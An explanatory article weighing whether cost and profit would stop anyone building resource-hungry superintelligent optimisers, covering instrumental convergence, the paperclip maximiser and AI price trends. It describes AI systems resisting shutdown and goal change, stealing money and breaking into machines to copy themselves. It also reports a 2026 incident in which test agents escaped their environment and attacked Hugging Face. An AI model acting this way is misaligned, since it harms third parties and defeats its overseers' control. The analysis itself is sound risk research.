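# Would economic incentives make resource-hungry superintelligent optimisers unprofitable?

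## What a resource-hungry superintelligent optimiser is

Since the early 2000s, some philosophers and computer scientists have warned about an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any person, which pursues one goal without limit and takes the energy, land and raw materials that people depend on. One economic reply, the argument from cost, is that such a system would be very expensive and its last improvements would be worth less than they cost, so nobody would build one or keep it running. Its reasoning comes from how firms decide how much to produce. The warning comes from the theory of goal-directed machines, and the two sides often use the same words, especially "cost" and "resources", for different things.

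### Optimisers, satisficers and superintelligence

An optimiser is a system that chooses actions to make some measured quantity as large, or as small, as it can. A satnav that searches for the shortest route is a modest example. The textbook version comes from economics, where an agent attaches a number, its utility, to every possible outcome, multiplies each number by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results:

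V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here the x's are the possible outcomes, the p's their probabilities and u the utility. The agent takes whichever option has the highest V. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses the example of a bet that loses €10 or wins €20 with equal chances. If utility equals money, the bet is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the value falls to zero, so the agent prefers the even-chance bet. A higher V is always better, because the formula sets no level at which a result is good enough.

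A satisficer, by contrast, stops once a result is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon proposed this in 1955 as a more realistic account of how people choose, and *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) traces how economists and psychologists have used the idea since. Simon's chooser has an aspiration level, the minimum that counts as acceptable, and searches the options until one meets it. A house buyer might set a maximum price and a minimum floor area, and take the first house that meets both. If no house does, the buyer relaxes one of the thresholds and keeps looking. In the simplest version, every option is worth either 1 (satisfactory) or 0 (unsatisfactory), so a house that beats the thresholds by a wide margin is worth no more than one that just meets them.

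A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar definition in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which is good only at chess. It also excludes corporations and the scientific community, which can do things no individual could but are too loosely joined to count as a single intellect, and which perform much worse than one person in many fields. The definition doesn't require a superintelligence to be an optimiser, but the worry is about systems that are both.

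### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's 2003 paper also contains the best-known example of such a system. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and its top goal becomes making as many paperclips as possible. The system turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It acts without malice, but its goal gives no weight to human life. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, since a different one would mean fewer paperclips.

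The paperclip example is deliberately silly. According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), it is used because nobody is likely to build a system with that goal, and because the goal carries little emotional charge, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Paperclips stand for any goal without an upper limit, such as increasing sales or market share, so the fact that no firm would order a paperclip maximiser does not remove the worry.

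Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. This is his answer to readers who, as often happens, object that such a capable mind would see that paperclips are pointless. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which serves foolish ends as well as noble ones. The philosophers Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for this kind of intelligence, but they think a system would threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind, which includes the ability to reflect on its own goals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, are unconvinced, because history offers vivid examples of people who threatened large parts of humanity without rethinking their goals.

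### Why open-ended goals lead to resource gathering

The argument that a harmless goal can lead to a hunger for resources comes mostly from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) considers a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games of chess as possible against good players. More computing power would let the robot search further through possible moves, and money would buy chess books and tutors. Computing power and money both raise the expected number of wins, so a robot that picks the action with the highest expected utility will gather both. Its utility function counts only wins, so stolen money is as useful to it as the same amount earned honestly, provided it gets away with the theft. The robot also benefits from getting resources early, because it can use them for longer and keep them from its rivals. In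 *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) calls such tendencies drives and expects them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

Bostrom generalised the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else. He argued that some instrumental goals make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples include gathering resources, self-preservation and improving technology.

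Bostrom thinks the system would keep seeking resources even after it had enough to run on. With advanced technology, raw matter and energy can serve almost any purpose, from faster computing to backup copies and defences, so there is always a further use for them. Getting more would also become much easier, since building and launching a single spacecraft that copies itself from whatever it finds could open up a large part of the universe. Even a system whose goals concerned only its home planet could use the extra resources to calculate better ways of running the planet and to guard it.

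Small goals do not reliably prevent this. Bostrom imagines an expected-utility maximiser whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could still be slightly wrong about the count or the quality. Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 1 and failure 0, and that the system is 99.9 per cent sure it has succeeded. If another inspection can raise that to 99.99 per cent, expected utility rises by 0.0009, which is reason enough to inspect again and to acquire the equipment for it. The gains shrink with every inspection, but the system continues as long as checking has no relevant downside for it and no other action has higher expected utility. A satisficer with the same goal and a threshold of 99.9 per cent would stop once it reached that threshold.

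Bostrom does take into account the resources a system must use to acquire more, but as something the system weighs against its own goal. He accepts that this can limit how much it gathers. Agents without the technology to acquire resources easily may often find that gathering more is not worth what it takes, and the same may hold for agents that face rivals of similar strength. A reason to gather more is much weaker than a reason to take everything, which also depends on what rivals can do and how many resources the taking would use.

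Bales and colleagues support the thesis with an easy case, an AI that proves mathematical theorems and could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computing. They also point out that some goals, such as doing nothing, gain little from money. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a stronger objection, that human intentions and training methods constrain the goals future systems will really have, so a claim about a wide range of possible goals may not apply to them. The philosopher Gallow examined the proposed instrumental goals and concluded that some plausibly converge while others do not, though his negative results assume a system with desires picked at random, and engineers do not pick them that way. The argument from cost concerns goals that someone would pay for, and extra money and computing would help with most of these, whether profits, proofs or new medicines.

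In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke out of their test environment, compromised outside cloud machines and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated the incident. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, reported that the agents had worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful, and that no task prompt had asked for this. The agents were far from superintelligent and were trying to cheat on a test, so the case is some evidence of a general tendency to seek resources but doesn't show how far that tendency would go.

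### Paid-for and acquired resources

"Resource-hungry" can refer to two kinds of resources. Paid-for resources are the computing, energy, materials and labour that an owner buys to build and run a system. Acquired resources are those the system obtains by its own actions, whether or not its owner pays for them or approves.

A program can use a lot of resources without acquiring any beyond those it was given. A weather agency may buy a supercomputer, pay for the electricity and the scientists, and run a climate model for weeks. The model uses only the processors the agency assigns to it, and stops after writing its results to disk. A bigger budget would not change that. A computer worm, a short program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network, does acquire resources. Its author may need only a laptop and a few spare evenings, yet the worm can spread to thousands of other people's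 machines, whose owners pay for the electricity and the repairs. The worm isn't intelligent, so acquiring resources at other people's expense requires neither superintelligence nor a large budget.

An owner's accounts record paid-for resources, but they record acquired resources only if somebody bills the owner. This matters because the argument from cost starts from paid-for resources, whereas the paperclip maximiser does its damage through acquired ones. Software can easily acquire resources without paying for them. The chess robot in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) breaks into other machines and copies itself onto them. Bostrom notes that once the first artificial intelligence exists, each further copy costs almost nothing apart from the hardware. A system that has broken into someone else's computer has not paid for the hardware either.

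### Where a paperclip factory stops

A small paperclip workshop can illustrate the economic terms on the owner's side. The owner buys a press for $100,000. This is a fixed cost, which she pays once whether the press makes one box of clips or a million. Wire, electricity and wages are running costs, which rise with every box. The first boxes of the day cost her about 40 cents each. As the day goes on, she pays overtime and the press breaks down more often, so each box costs 0.08 cents more than the one before. Every box sells for $2.

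The marginal return on a resource is the extra value gained from one more unit of it. Here the wire, power and labour for one more box bring in $2 however many boxes she has already made, and only the cost of making each additional box changes.

| Boxes per day | Cost of the last box | Price of a box | Day's surplus, before paying for the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1.20 | $2.00 | $1,200 |
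| 2,000 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $1,600 |
| 3,000 | $2.80 | $2.00 | $1,200 |
| 4,000 | $3.60 | $2.00 | $0 |

For q boxes the surplus is 1.6q − 0.0004q² dollars, which peaks at q = 2,000. She stops there because the next box would cost slightly more than it sells for. The price of the press affects whether she should have opened the workshop at all, but not how many boxes she should make. At $1,600 a day, the press pays for itself in 63 working days. Someone who buys the services of an AI system faces the same kind of calculation, and the profitable level is the amount of optimisation at which one more unit costs as much as it returns to the buyer.

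Suppose the press also keeps the neighbours awake, and they value the harm at 30 cents a box. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the person who decides. If the owner had to pay it, she would stop at 1,625 boxes. She doesn't have to, so she makes 2,000, and her accounts show a healthy business.

A paperclip maximiser running the same workshop would value money only as a means to making more paperclips, so it might accept the loss on boxes beyond the 2,000th. If its goal covered only today's output and it could spend only the workshop's takings, it would make 4,000 boxes, the point at which the surplus runs out. A maximiser with a longer horizon might well stop at 2,000 boxes for a while, as the owner does, and put the whole profit into a second press and then a third. For the first year or two, its accounts could look like those of an ambitious firm.

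Omohundro expects such a system to move each resource to wherever another unit adds most to its goal, until the marginal contributions are equal everywhere, much as a competent manager does. The manager eventually stops using more resources because their cost is deducted from profit, whereas a goal of maximising the number of paperclips includes no such deduction.

In a remark quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician Leonard Savage described a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π. Calculating the digit would settle the bet, but it would be wasteful if the calculation cost more than the prize. One of Bostrom's examples of a possible AI goal is to calculate the digits of π indefinitely. Because the digits themselves are that system's goal, using resources to calculate one is wasteful only if the same resources would yield more digits some other way.

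## The argument that such a system would cost more than it earns

The owner of the paperclip workshop stops at 2,000 boxes because the next box would lose her money. Defenders of the argument from cost expect whoever pays for a superintelligence to stop in the same way, long before the system threatens anyone. The full argument needs five premises:

1. An optimiser that could cause a catastrophe needs very large resources.
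2. Past some point, more optimisation returns less than it costs.
3. Buyers want bounded results, such as a delivery route or a drug that works.
4. The owner's budget limits what the system uses.
5. Profit guides everyone who is able to build such a system.

So nobody will build one, or, if somebody does, the owner will shut it down.

Diminishing returns and bounded demand are separate reasons to think such a system would cost more than it earns. A hedge fund may want as much profit as it can get and still stop buying processors when the next one would not pay for itself. A hospital that wants next month's staff rota has no use for further optimisation once it has a rota that works, even if the optimisation is free.

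The premise about budgets matters because the high price of a catastrophic system protects people only if the system can't obtain resources that its owner doesn't pay for. The premise about profit is that nobody will build an unprofitable system. It has to hold for everyone with the means to build one, since one exception is enough to produce the system. Shutting the system down also requires that its owner notice the loss in time and that the system not prevent the shutdown. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would resist being switched off for the same reason that it would resist a change of goal.

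### Who has argued for it

No single author sets out all five premises. Parts of the argument appear in forum posts, essays and a policy paper, several of which were written for other purposes.

The most openly economic argument is in evelynciara's short note on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can perform any task instead of a chosen few. evelynciara argues that most firms get by with simple models, because no competent data scientist uses a sophisticated one where a simple one would do, and that only a few technology companies have the money or the motive to build large models. It is also much harder to write tests for an AGI than for an AI with a few tasks, and an AGI project would have a huge opportunity cost, which is what the same money could have earned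 elsewhere. evelynciara thinks people have a comparative advantage in planning, and technology in jobs such as large-scale image recognition, so most firms ought to hire people and buy machines that complement them.

These reasons apply to most firms, but the argument from cost requires one that applies to all of them. A bakery doesn't build its own power station, but it buys electricity from a company that did. A few developers can spread the cost of one large model over many customers who would never build their own. The difficulty of testing deters only developers who intend to test. The note also dates from a time when a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) counted as state of the art, so its description of what ordinary firms use is old.

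evelynciara's remaining reason, diminishing returns to the size of a model, is the closest to the workshop owner's. Researchers usually relate size to training loss, a measure of the model's errors on its training data, by a power law, in which each doubling of size cuts the loss by the same percentage. Take an invented case where the loss starts at 4.00 and each doubling removes 6.7 per cent of it. Three doublings bring it to 3.73, 3.48 and 3.25, which are improvements of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.23. The improvements shrink slowly, but if cost rises in line with size, each doubling costs twice as much as the one before. The price of a given improvement therefore more than doubles every time.

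However, evelynciara argues that a small reduction in loss can still bring a large increase in profit, because software often has superstar economics, in which the best product earns far more than the next best. In the note's example, the best search engine is a hundred times as profitable as its closest rival. Improving performance from 97 to 98 per cent might then greatly increase a company's profits, even if the rise from 96 to 97 had not.

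In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, an older essay that was online by November 2011, XiXiDu argues that without advanced nanotechnology a system could not make its own processors. It would have to buy shares in chip manufacturers, persuade people to build what it needed and avoid suspicion throughout. It would have to do all this with the intelligence it started with, because it would need the new hardware to become more intelligent. XiXiDu thinks that the builders of a catastrophic paperclip machine would have to be skilled enough to make something that could take over the universe, yet forget to give it limits of time, space and energy. Such limits are harder to write than this suggests, as Bostrom's 32-paperclip example illustrates.

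A reader's comment beneath the essay gives a mathematical reason to expect high costs. Designing circuit boards involves a version of the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of points. Ten points allow 181,440 different round trips and twenty allow about 61 million billion, so checking every trip soon takes too much computation. The commenter conceded that practical cases may be much easier than the worst ones. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, considers this reasoning highly unlikely to succeed. It leaves out additional resources and the large rewards that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. It also leaves out constant factors. One method can be a thousand times faster than another even if their running times grow at the same rate. A good route is also enough for a chip designer, even if a shorter one exists.

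Hanania's main objection to predictions of doom in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (the Chinese Communist Party) is also diminishing returns, but he means returns in power over the world from extra intelligence, not in money. In his reading of the paperclip story, a fly scores 4 on a scale of intelligence, an ape 40, an ordinary person 100 and a superintelligence a thousand or a million, and power is assumed to keep rising with the score. If power levels off instead, a catastrophe becomes harder to cause, however much is spent. This would raise the dangerous level, the amount of optimisation above which a system with wrong goals could cause a catastrophe, but it would not determine when a buyer should stop paying for more.

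Milton Mueller, a public policy scholar who directs the Internet Governance Project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in his May 2024 white paper, *The Myth of AGI*, that takeover scenarios ignore economic and physical limits. The Internet Governance Project (2024) lists three fallacies he finds in these scenarios: the idea of general intelligence in machines, the attribution of human-like goals and self-preservation to them, and a mistaken view of the power of superior calculation. He also wrote about the subject in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. Malone's news report on the article briefly mentions his physical point, that an AI cannot survive or act in the physical world on its own.

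A machine that relies on people for electricity and repairs needs either their cooperation or a great deal of equipment. Mueller's physical point therefore supports the premise that such a system would need large resources, but it doesn't show that those resources would cost more than they earned. His objection to human-like goals in machines, if it is right, is reassuring whatever the system costs, so it isn't part of the argument from cost.

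Economists have also asked what the machine itself would find worthwhile. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models the choices of a superintelligence that makes paperclips, and finds that it voluntarily limits its superintelligent abilities under a wide set of circumstances. XiXiDu suggests more loosely that if each gain in intelligence requires enough computing, a perfectly rational machine might do better to pursue its goal with the intelligence it already has. A paperclip maximiser that restrained itself would be harmless even if its owner would gladly have paid for more intelligence. Both arguments therefore concern the machine's incentives, and neither supports the premises about buyers and budgets.

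The argument assumes that the owner's budget limits what the system uses and that everyone capable of building one is out for profit. None of these writers states either assumption outright. XiXiDu comes closest to stating the first, by arguing that gathering resources by itself would be slow and conspicuous for a system. The second is implicit in evelynciara's note, whose title and text are about companies. Both assumptions are easy to overlook because they hold for most ordinary products. For example, a refrigerator uses the electricity its owner pays for, and its manufacturer drops a model that loses money.

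### Carlsmith's premises about feasibility and incentives

The argument from cost conflicts with two premises in a well-known case for AI risk, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021): that by 2070 it will become "possible and financially feasible" to build a certain kind of powerful AI system, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith gave the first premise a 65 per cent chance and the second, if the first holds, an 80 per cent chance, which makes 52 per cent for both. Four more premises concern the difficulty of giving such systems safe goals, their attempts to gain power, and the consequences for humanity. From all six, he estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that such systems will destroy humanity's long-term potential by 2070. In May 2022 he raised this to more than 10 per cent.

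If the argument from cost convinced someone that strong incentives had only a 10 per cent chance, but they accepted Carlsmith's other figures from 2021, the total would fall from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. Carlsmith warns, however, that his total is a lower bound, partly because people might build these systems without strong incentives, for instance out of scientific curiosity.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls the two premises Possibility and Incentives. He notes that a critic could challenge Incentives on financial or sociopolitical grounds, by arguing that nobody with the means to build such systems will have a strong reason to, and he cites Cremer and Kemp for an example. He instead questions whether the machines would seek that much power.

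A system can be "too expensive" in two senses. It is financially infeasible if it costs more than anyone can raise. If someone could afford it but has better uses for the money, it is feasible, but they have no incentive to build it. For example, a billionaire could afford to build a full-size Eiffel Tower in the garden but has little reason to. Most of evelynciara's reasons concern incentives, and a fall in prices or a new source of revenue could weaken them.

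Carlsmith's systems are also much less extreme than a paperclip maximiser. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world good enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. He doesn't require superintelligence, and he says such a system need not maximise expected utility or have simple, long-term goals. Proving that nobody will ever pay for unlimited optimisation would therefore not refute either of his premises. A critic would have to show that organisations have little reason to pay for competent, well-informed planning, which they already pay managers to do.

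Carlsmith also uses "incentive" broadly. If people will pay a lot for tables, and the cheapest way to make them is out of flammable wood, he counts this as an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much, or more, for fire-resistant ones. A buyer who wants a bounded result can therefore create an incentive to build a system capable of far more, if that system is the cheapest way to get the result. Carlsmith suggests that many useful tasks may come with little training data, and that the most efficient way to automate them might be to train one general planner and adapt it to each task. He also suggests that planning might emerge by accident in systems trained for something else. But he gives most weight to the usefulness of planning, because selling products, running experiments and winning wars all involve choosing actions by their likely effects.

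The remaining 20 per cent comes mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems will do the work instead. Carlsmith and evelynciara both doubt that a firm needs a sophisticated planner where simple tools will do. But Carlsmith also describes how simple tools could add up to a planner. One program predicts how a plan would affect a company's long-term earnings, and another generates plans that the first rates highly. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides it into jobs for further programs. No single program has the goal of raising the company's earnings, but together they do the strategic planning of a chief executive.

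### Where a firm stops buying

A small model shows what follows from diminishing returns to the buyer. All its numbers are invented. A firm buys C units of computing at a price of c dollars each and gains A·C^β dollars from using them. A sets the scale of the gain, and β, a number between 0 and 1, determines how quickly returns diminish. With β = 0.5, doubling the computing multiplies the gain by 1.41. With β = 0.9, it multiplies the gain by 1.87. The firm's surplus is:

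surplus = A·C^β − c·C

The marginal return is βA·C^(β−1), which falls as C grows. The firm stops where the marginal return equals the price:

βA·C^(β−1) = c, so C* = (βA/c)^(1/(1−β))

C* is the most profitable level. Suppose β = 0.5, A = 100 and c = $1. At 100 units, one more unit brings in about $5 and costs $1, so the firm keeps buying. At 2,500 units, one more brings in only the $1 it costs, so the firm stops. By then it has earned $5,000 and spent $2,500, leaving a profit of $2,500.

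If the price of computing halves, the firm buys 10,000 units. In general, halving the price multiplies the purchase by 2^(1/(1−β)), which is 4 when β = 0.5 and 1,024 when β = 0.9. The table compares these two cases, with A set to about 2.43 in the second so that both firms buy 2,500 units when the price is a dollar.

| β | Price of a unit | Units bought | Gain | Spending | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
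| 0.5 | $1.00 | 2,500 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 0.5 | $0.50 | 10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.9 | $1.00 | 2,500 | $2,778 | $2,500 | $278 |
| 0.9 | $0.50 | 2,560,000 | $1,422,222 | $1,280,000 | $142,222 |

Suppose that the dangerous level is 8,000 units. A firm that pays a dollar a unit buys far less than that, but at 50 cents a unit it buys more. With β = 0.5, its purchase reaches the dangerous level when the price falls to about 56 cents. With β = 0.9, a fall to 89 cents is enough. The firm can also reach that level without any change in price if its results become more valuable, because C* depends on A divided by c. If it finds a use worth twice as much per result, it will buy as much computing as it would if the price had halved.

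Diminishing returns imply that a stopping point exists, but not that it is safe. The formula includes only A, β and c, which describe the firm's customers and suppliers, whereas the dangerous level depends on what the system could do to everybody else. Similarly, a trawler owner can work out the most profitable catch from the prices of fish and fuel without knowing how many fish the sea can lose. The model also counts only the computing that the firm buys, so a system that acquires more by its own actions could reach the dangerous level on a smaller budget.

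evelynciara's point about superstar economics suggests how β could come to be high. Suppose a product's performance rises only as C^0.3, so that doubling the computing improves it by 23 per cent, but revenue rises with the cube of performance because customers crowd towards the best product. Revenue then rises as C^0.9. If it rose with the fourth power of performance, the exponent would be 1.2, each unit would return more than the one before, and the model would have no profitable stopping point. The firm would carry on until it ran out of customers, chips or credit.

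A system can also grow past its most profitable level and still earn more than it costs. With β = 0.5 and a price of a dollar per unit, the firm's profit peaks at 2,500 units, but it doesn't make an overall loss until it buys more than 10,000. At 8,000 units it earns $8,944 and spends $8,000. A company that rewards its managers for growth could run a system at the dangerous level and report a profit every year.

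A high cost of entry delays the purchase, but it can also make the first purchase a large one. Suppose the same firm must spend $4,500 designing the system before it can use any computing. At a dollar a unit, the surplus before design costs would be only $2,500, so the firm builds nothing, which is consistent with the argument from cost. It starts building when the price falls to about 56 cents, where the surplus just covers the design. At that price the most profitable purchase is 8,100 units, so the first system the firm runs is already above the dangerous level.

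## Whether the costs of powerful AI exceed the returns

The firm in that model knows what computing costs and what it will earn from it, whereas real developers have to guess at both. A system of fixed capability can get cheaper to run every month while the best available system gets more expensive. A developer can lose money throughout if its spending on the next system grows faster than its income from the current one. The premise that a dangerous optimiser needs very large resources depends mostly on the price of a fixed capability, while the premise about diminishing returns depends on the price of each further improvement and on what customers gain from it.

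### The price of a fixed capability

Developers charge for most AI services by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Token prices alone are a poor guide to cost, because many recent models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated the cost of running whole tests. They multiplied token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software for the model to repair).

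They then fitted an equation to the data to separate the effect of time from that of performance:

log(cost of the test) = a + b × (log-odds of the score) + d × (years)

The log-odds of a score Y is ln(Y/(1 − Y)), so a rise from 98 to 99 per cent counts as a much bigger step than one from 50 to 51. The coefficient d gives the yearly change in cost for models with equal scores. The main analysis leaves out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, because a careful buyer would not choose it.

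| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at the same score | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

A value below 1 would mean that costs rose, so the result for software is compatible with no progress. Gundlach and colleagues put the overall fall in costs at five- to tenfold a year. The fall was fastest for strong models. On GPQA-Diamond, the cost of a score in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. Part of the fall comes from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, they looked at models with public parameters, which anyone can run, so nobody can charge much more than the hardware costs. After also allowing for cheaper hardware, they attribute roughly a threefold yearly fall to better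 algorithms.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent of them. In December GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, which is still equivalent to fivefold a year.

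*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At this rate, a $50,000 car would cost $296 after two years (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The decline slows with time, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. The cost falls by 66 per cent a quarter when a level of performance is new and by 32 per cent after two years, or about 75-fold and just under fivefold a year. According to the same article, developers may tune their models to popular benchmarks, which would exaggerate the trend, but tuning probably does not explain all of it.

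Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that prices fell much more slowly across the market as a whole. Zhu joined 21,024 posted token prices to a capability scale estimated from benchmark scores, and measured price changes in two ways. The first tracks each model's own price from month to month. It shows a fall of 7 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, because developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale and instead release a better one at a similar price. The second holds capability constant across old and new models, and shows a fall of about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59. Half of that decline came in two months when several cheap new models arrived, and this second index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

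A fall of 40 per cent is less than twofold, far smaller than the 13-fold fall in Roodman's report. Zhu's index averages list prices per token over hundreds of models, whereas Roodman follows whichever model does the job most cheaply. A business may see something like Roodman's rate if it switches supplier every few months, but it will see almost none of it if it stays with the same model. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but could not tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen. Zhu had only one measurement of token counts, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. An earlier version of the paper reported a result per task, which Zhu has withdrawn.

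The cheapest route matters most to the argument from cost, because a catastrophe requires only one builder, who is free to choose that route. Suppose a dangerous system costs $10 billion a year to run when it first becomes possible. If the cost falls fivefold a year, the same system would cost $80 million a year to run three years later. It would cost less than $5 million at Roodman's rate and about $2.2 billion at Zhu's. Nobody knows whether prices for exam questions predict the price of such a system, and these figures exclude the cost of training it. But the premise that a dangerous system needs very large resources is most likely to hold when someone first builds one, and at anything like the faster rates it would fail within a few years.

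### The price of the best available system

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the record-holding model on each benchmark rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once. If the price of computing falls to a tenth but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much computing, the new record costs ten times as much as the last. The range is wide and is based on only seven record-holders for GPQA-Diamond and five for each of the other benchmarks.

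Their figures also give a rough measure of diminishing returns. For GPQA-Diamond, they estimated how scores vary with spending among models released at the same time. Their coefficients are consistent with each other only if cost enters as a base-ten logarithm, in which case a tenfold rise in spending multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.8. That would raise a score of 50 per cent to 64, 80 per cent to 88, and 90 per cent to 94. A year's progress at constant cost roughly doubles the odds, so a customer gains slightly more by waiting a year than by paying ten times as much today. Spending has a larger effect in competition mathematics, where the same tenfold rise takes a score from 50 to 82 per cent.

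These numbers support the premise of diminishing returns for test scores but leave it open for revenue, which can rise much faster than scores in markets with the superstar economics that evelynciara described. The price trend also gives developers a reason to hurry. A developer can charge a premium for a new capability while nobody else can supply it, but if the capability's cost falls by two thirds in the first quarter, the developer has only months to do so.

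The cost of training leading language models has also grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI research reported by Hindustan Times. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023. Epoch AI estimates the figure for the third quarter of 2026 alone at nearly $10 billion, and estimates that this spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they reflect rising sales as well as more ambitious models.

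According to Redwood Research, a leading AI model costs roughly 3 per cent of what a human worker would for tasks at the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and this share has not risen as models have improved. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that a model completes half the time. A run costs more than it used to because the model is doing a longer job. Redwood therefore disagrees with the many people who conclude from rising bills that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, will soon cost too much to replace workers.

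The 3 per cent is the cost of one attempt, and half the attempts fail. If a person charges $1,000 for a task, an agent can attempt it for $30. When the agent fails, trying again may not help, since the task may be beyond it, so the firm hands the task to the person. The average cost is then $30 plus half of $1,000, or $530. This saves $470 per task, provided someone can recognise a failure quickly. If checking each result takes $470 worth of an expert's time, the saving disappears.

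### What customers gain

Customers' spending is indirect evidence of what they gain, since a firm that keeps paying presumably expects to get more back. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) compares run rates, which are recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, and more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. According to Anthropic, more than half of the Fortune 500 each brought it at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026 (*Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

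Some of this spending may be experimental. A company with billions in revenue can pay $100,000 to find out whether a tool is useful, and cancel if it isn't. In its draft prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that many large clients had no long-term contract. It also disclosed that two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

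The quality of the work is still uneven. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on its index of general capability, on real tasks from its own office. None met its standard for an employee. A model that falls short of that standard can still be worth its price, but a customer who has to correct its output gains less than the benchmark scores suggest, so the profitable level for that customer is lower.

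### Chips, electricity and capital

Demand for computing exceeds supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported an April forecast that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion in capital on AI in 2026, and that even this would not buy enough computing to meet demand. Epoch AI has since put AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. The shortage leads to rationing for heavy users. Kim (2026) describes customers who reach their usage limit after a few prompts and plan their working day around when it resets.

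A shortage keeps the price of computing up, so buyers purchase less than they otherwise would. It also indicates that most buyers still value another unit at no less than its price, since otherwise some chips would stand idle. But part of the demand comes from developers spending investors' money, so it may overstate what final customers would pay for. Axios also reports that total spending keeps rising as computing gets cheaper, because usage grows faster than prices fall. The firm in the C* model also spends more in total when the price drops.

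Chip supply is growing, and designers are getting more out of each chip. Epoch AI estimates that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that also counts memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold. A limit on the number of chips is therefore a looser limit on what AI systems can do. But Epoch AI thinks that producing chips much faster would require dramatic changes to the economy, because AI investment is already so large.

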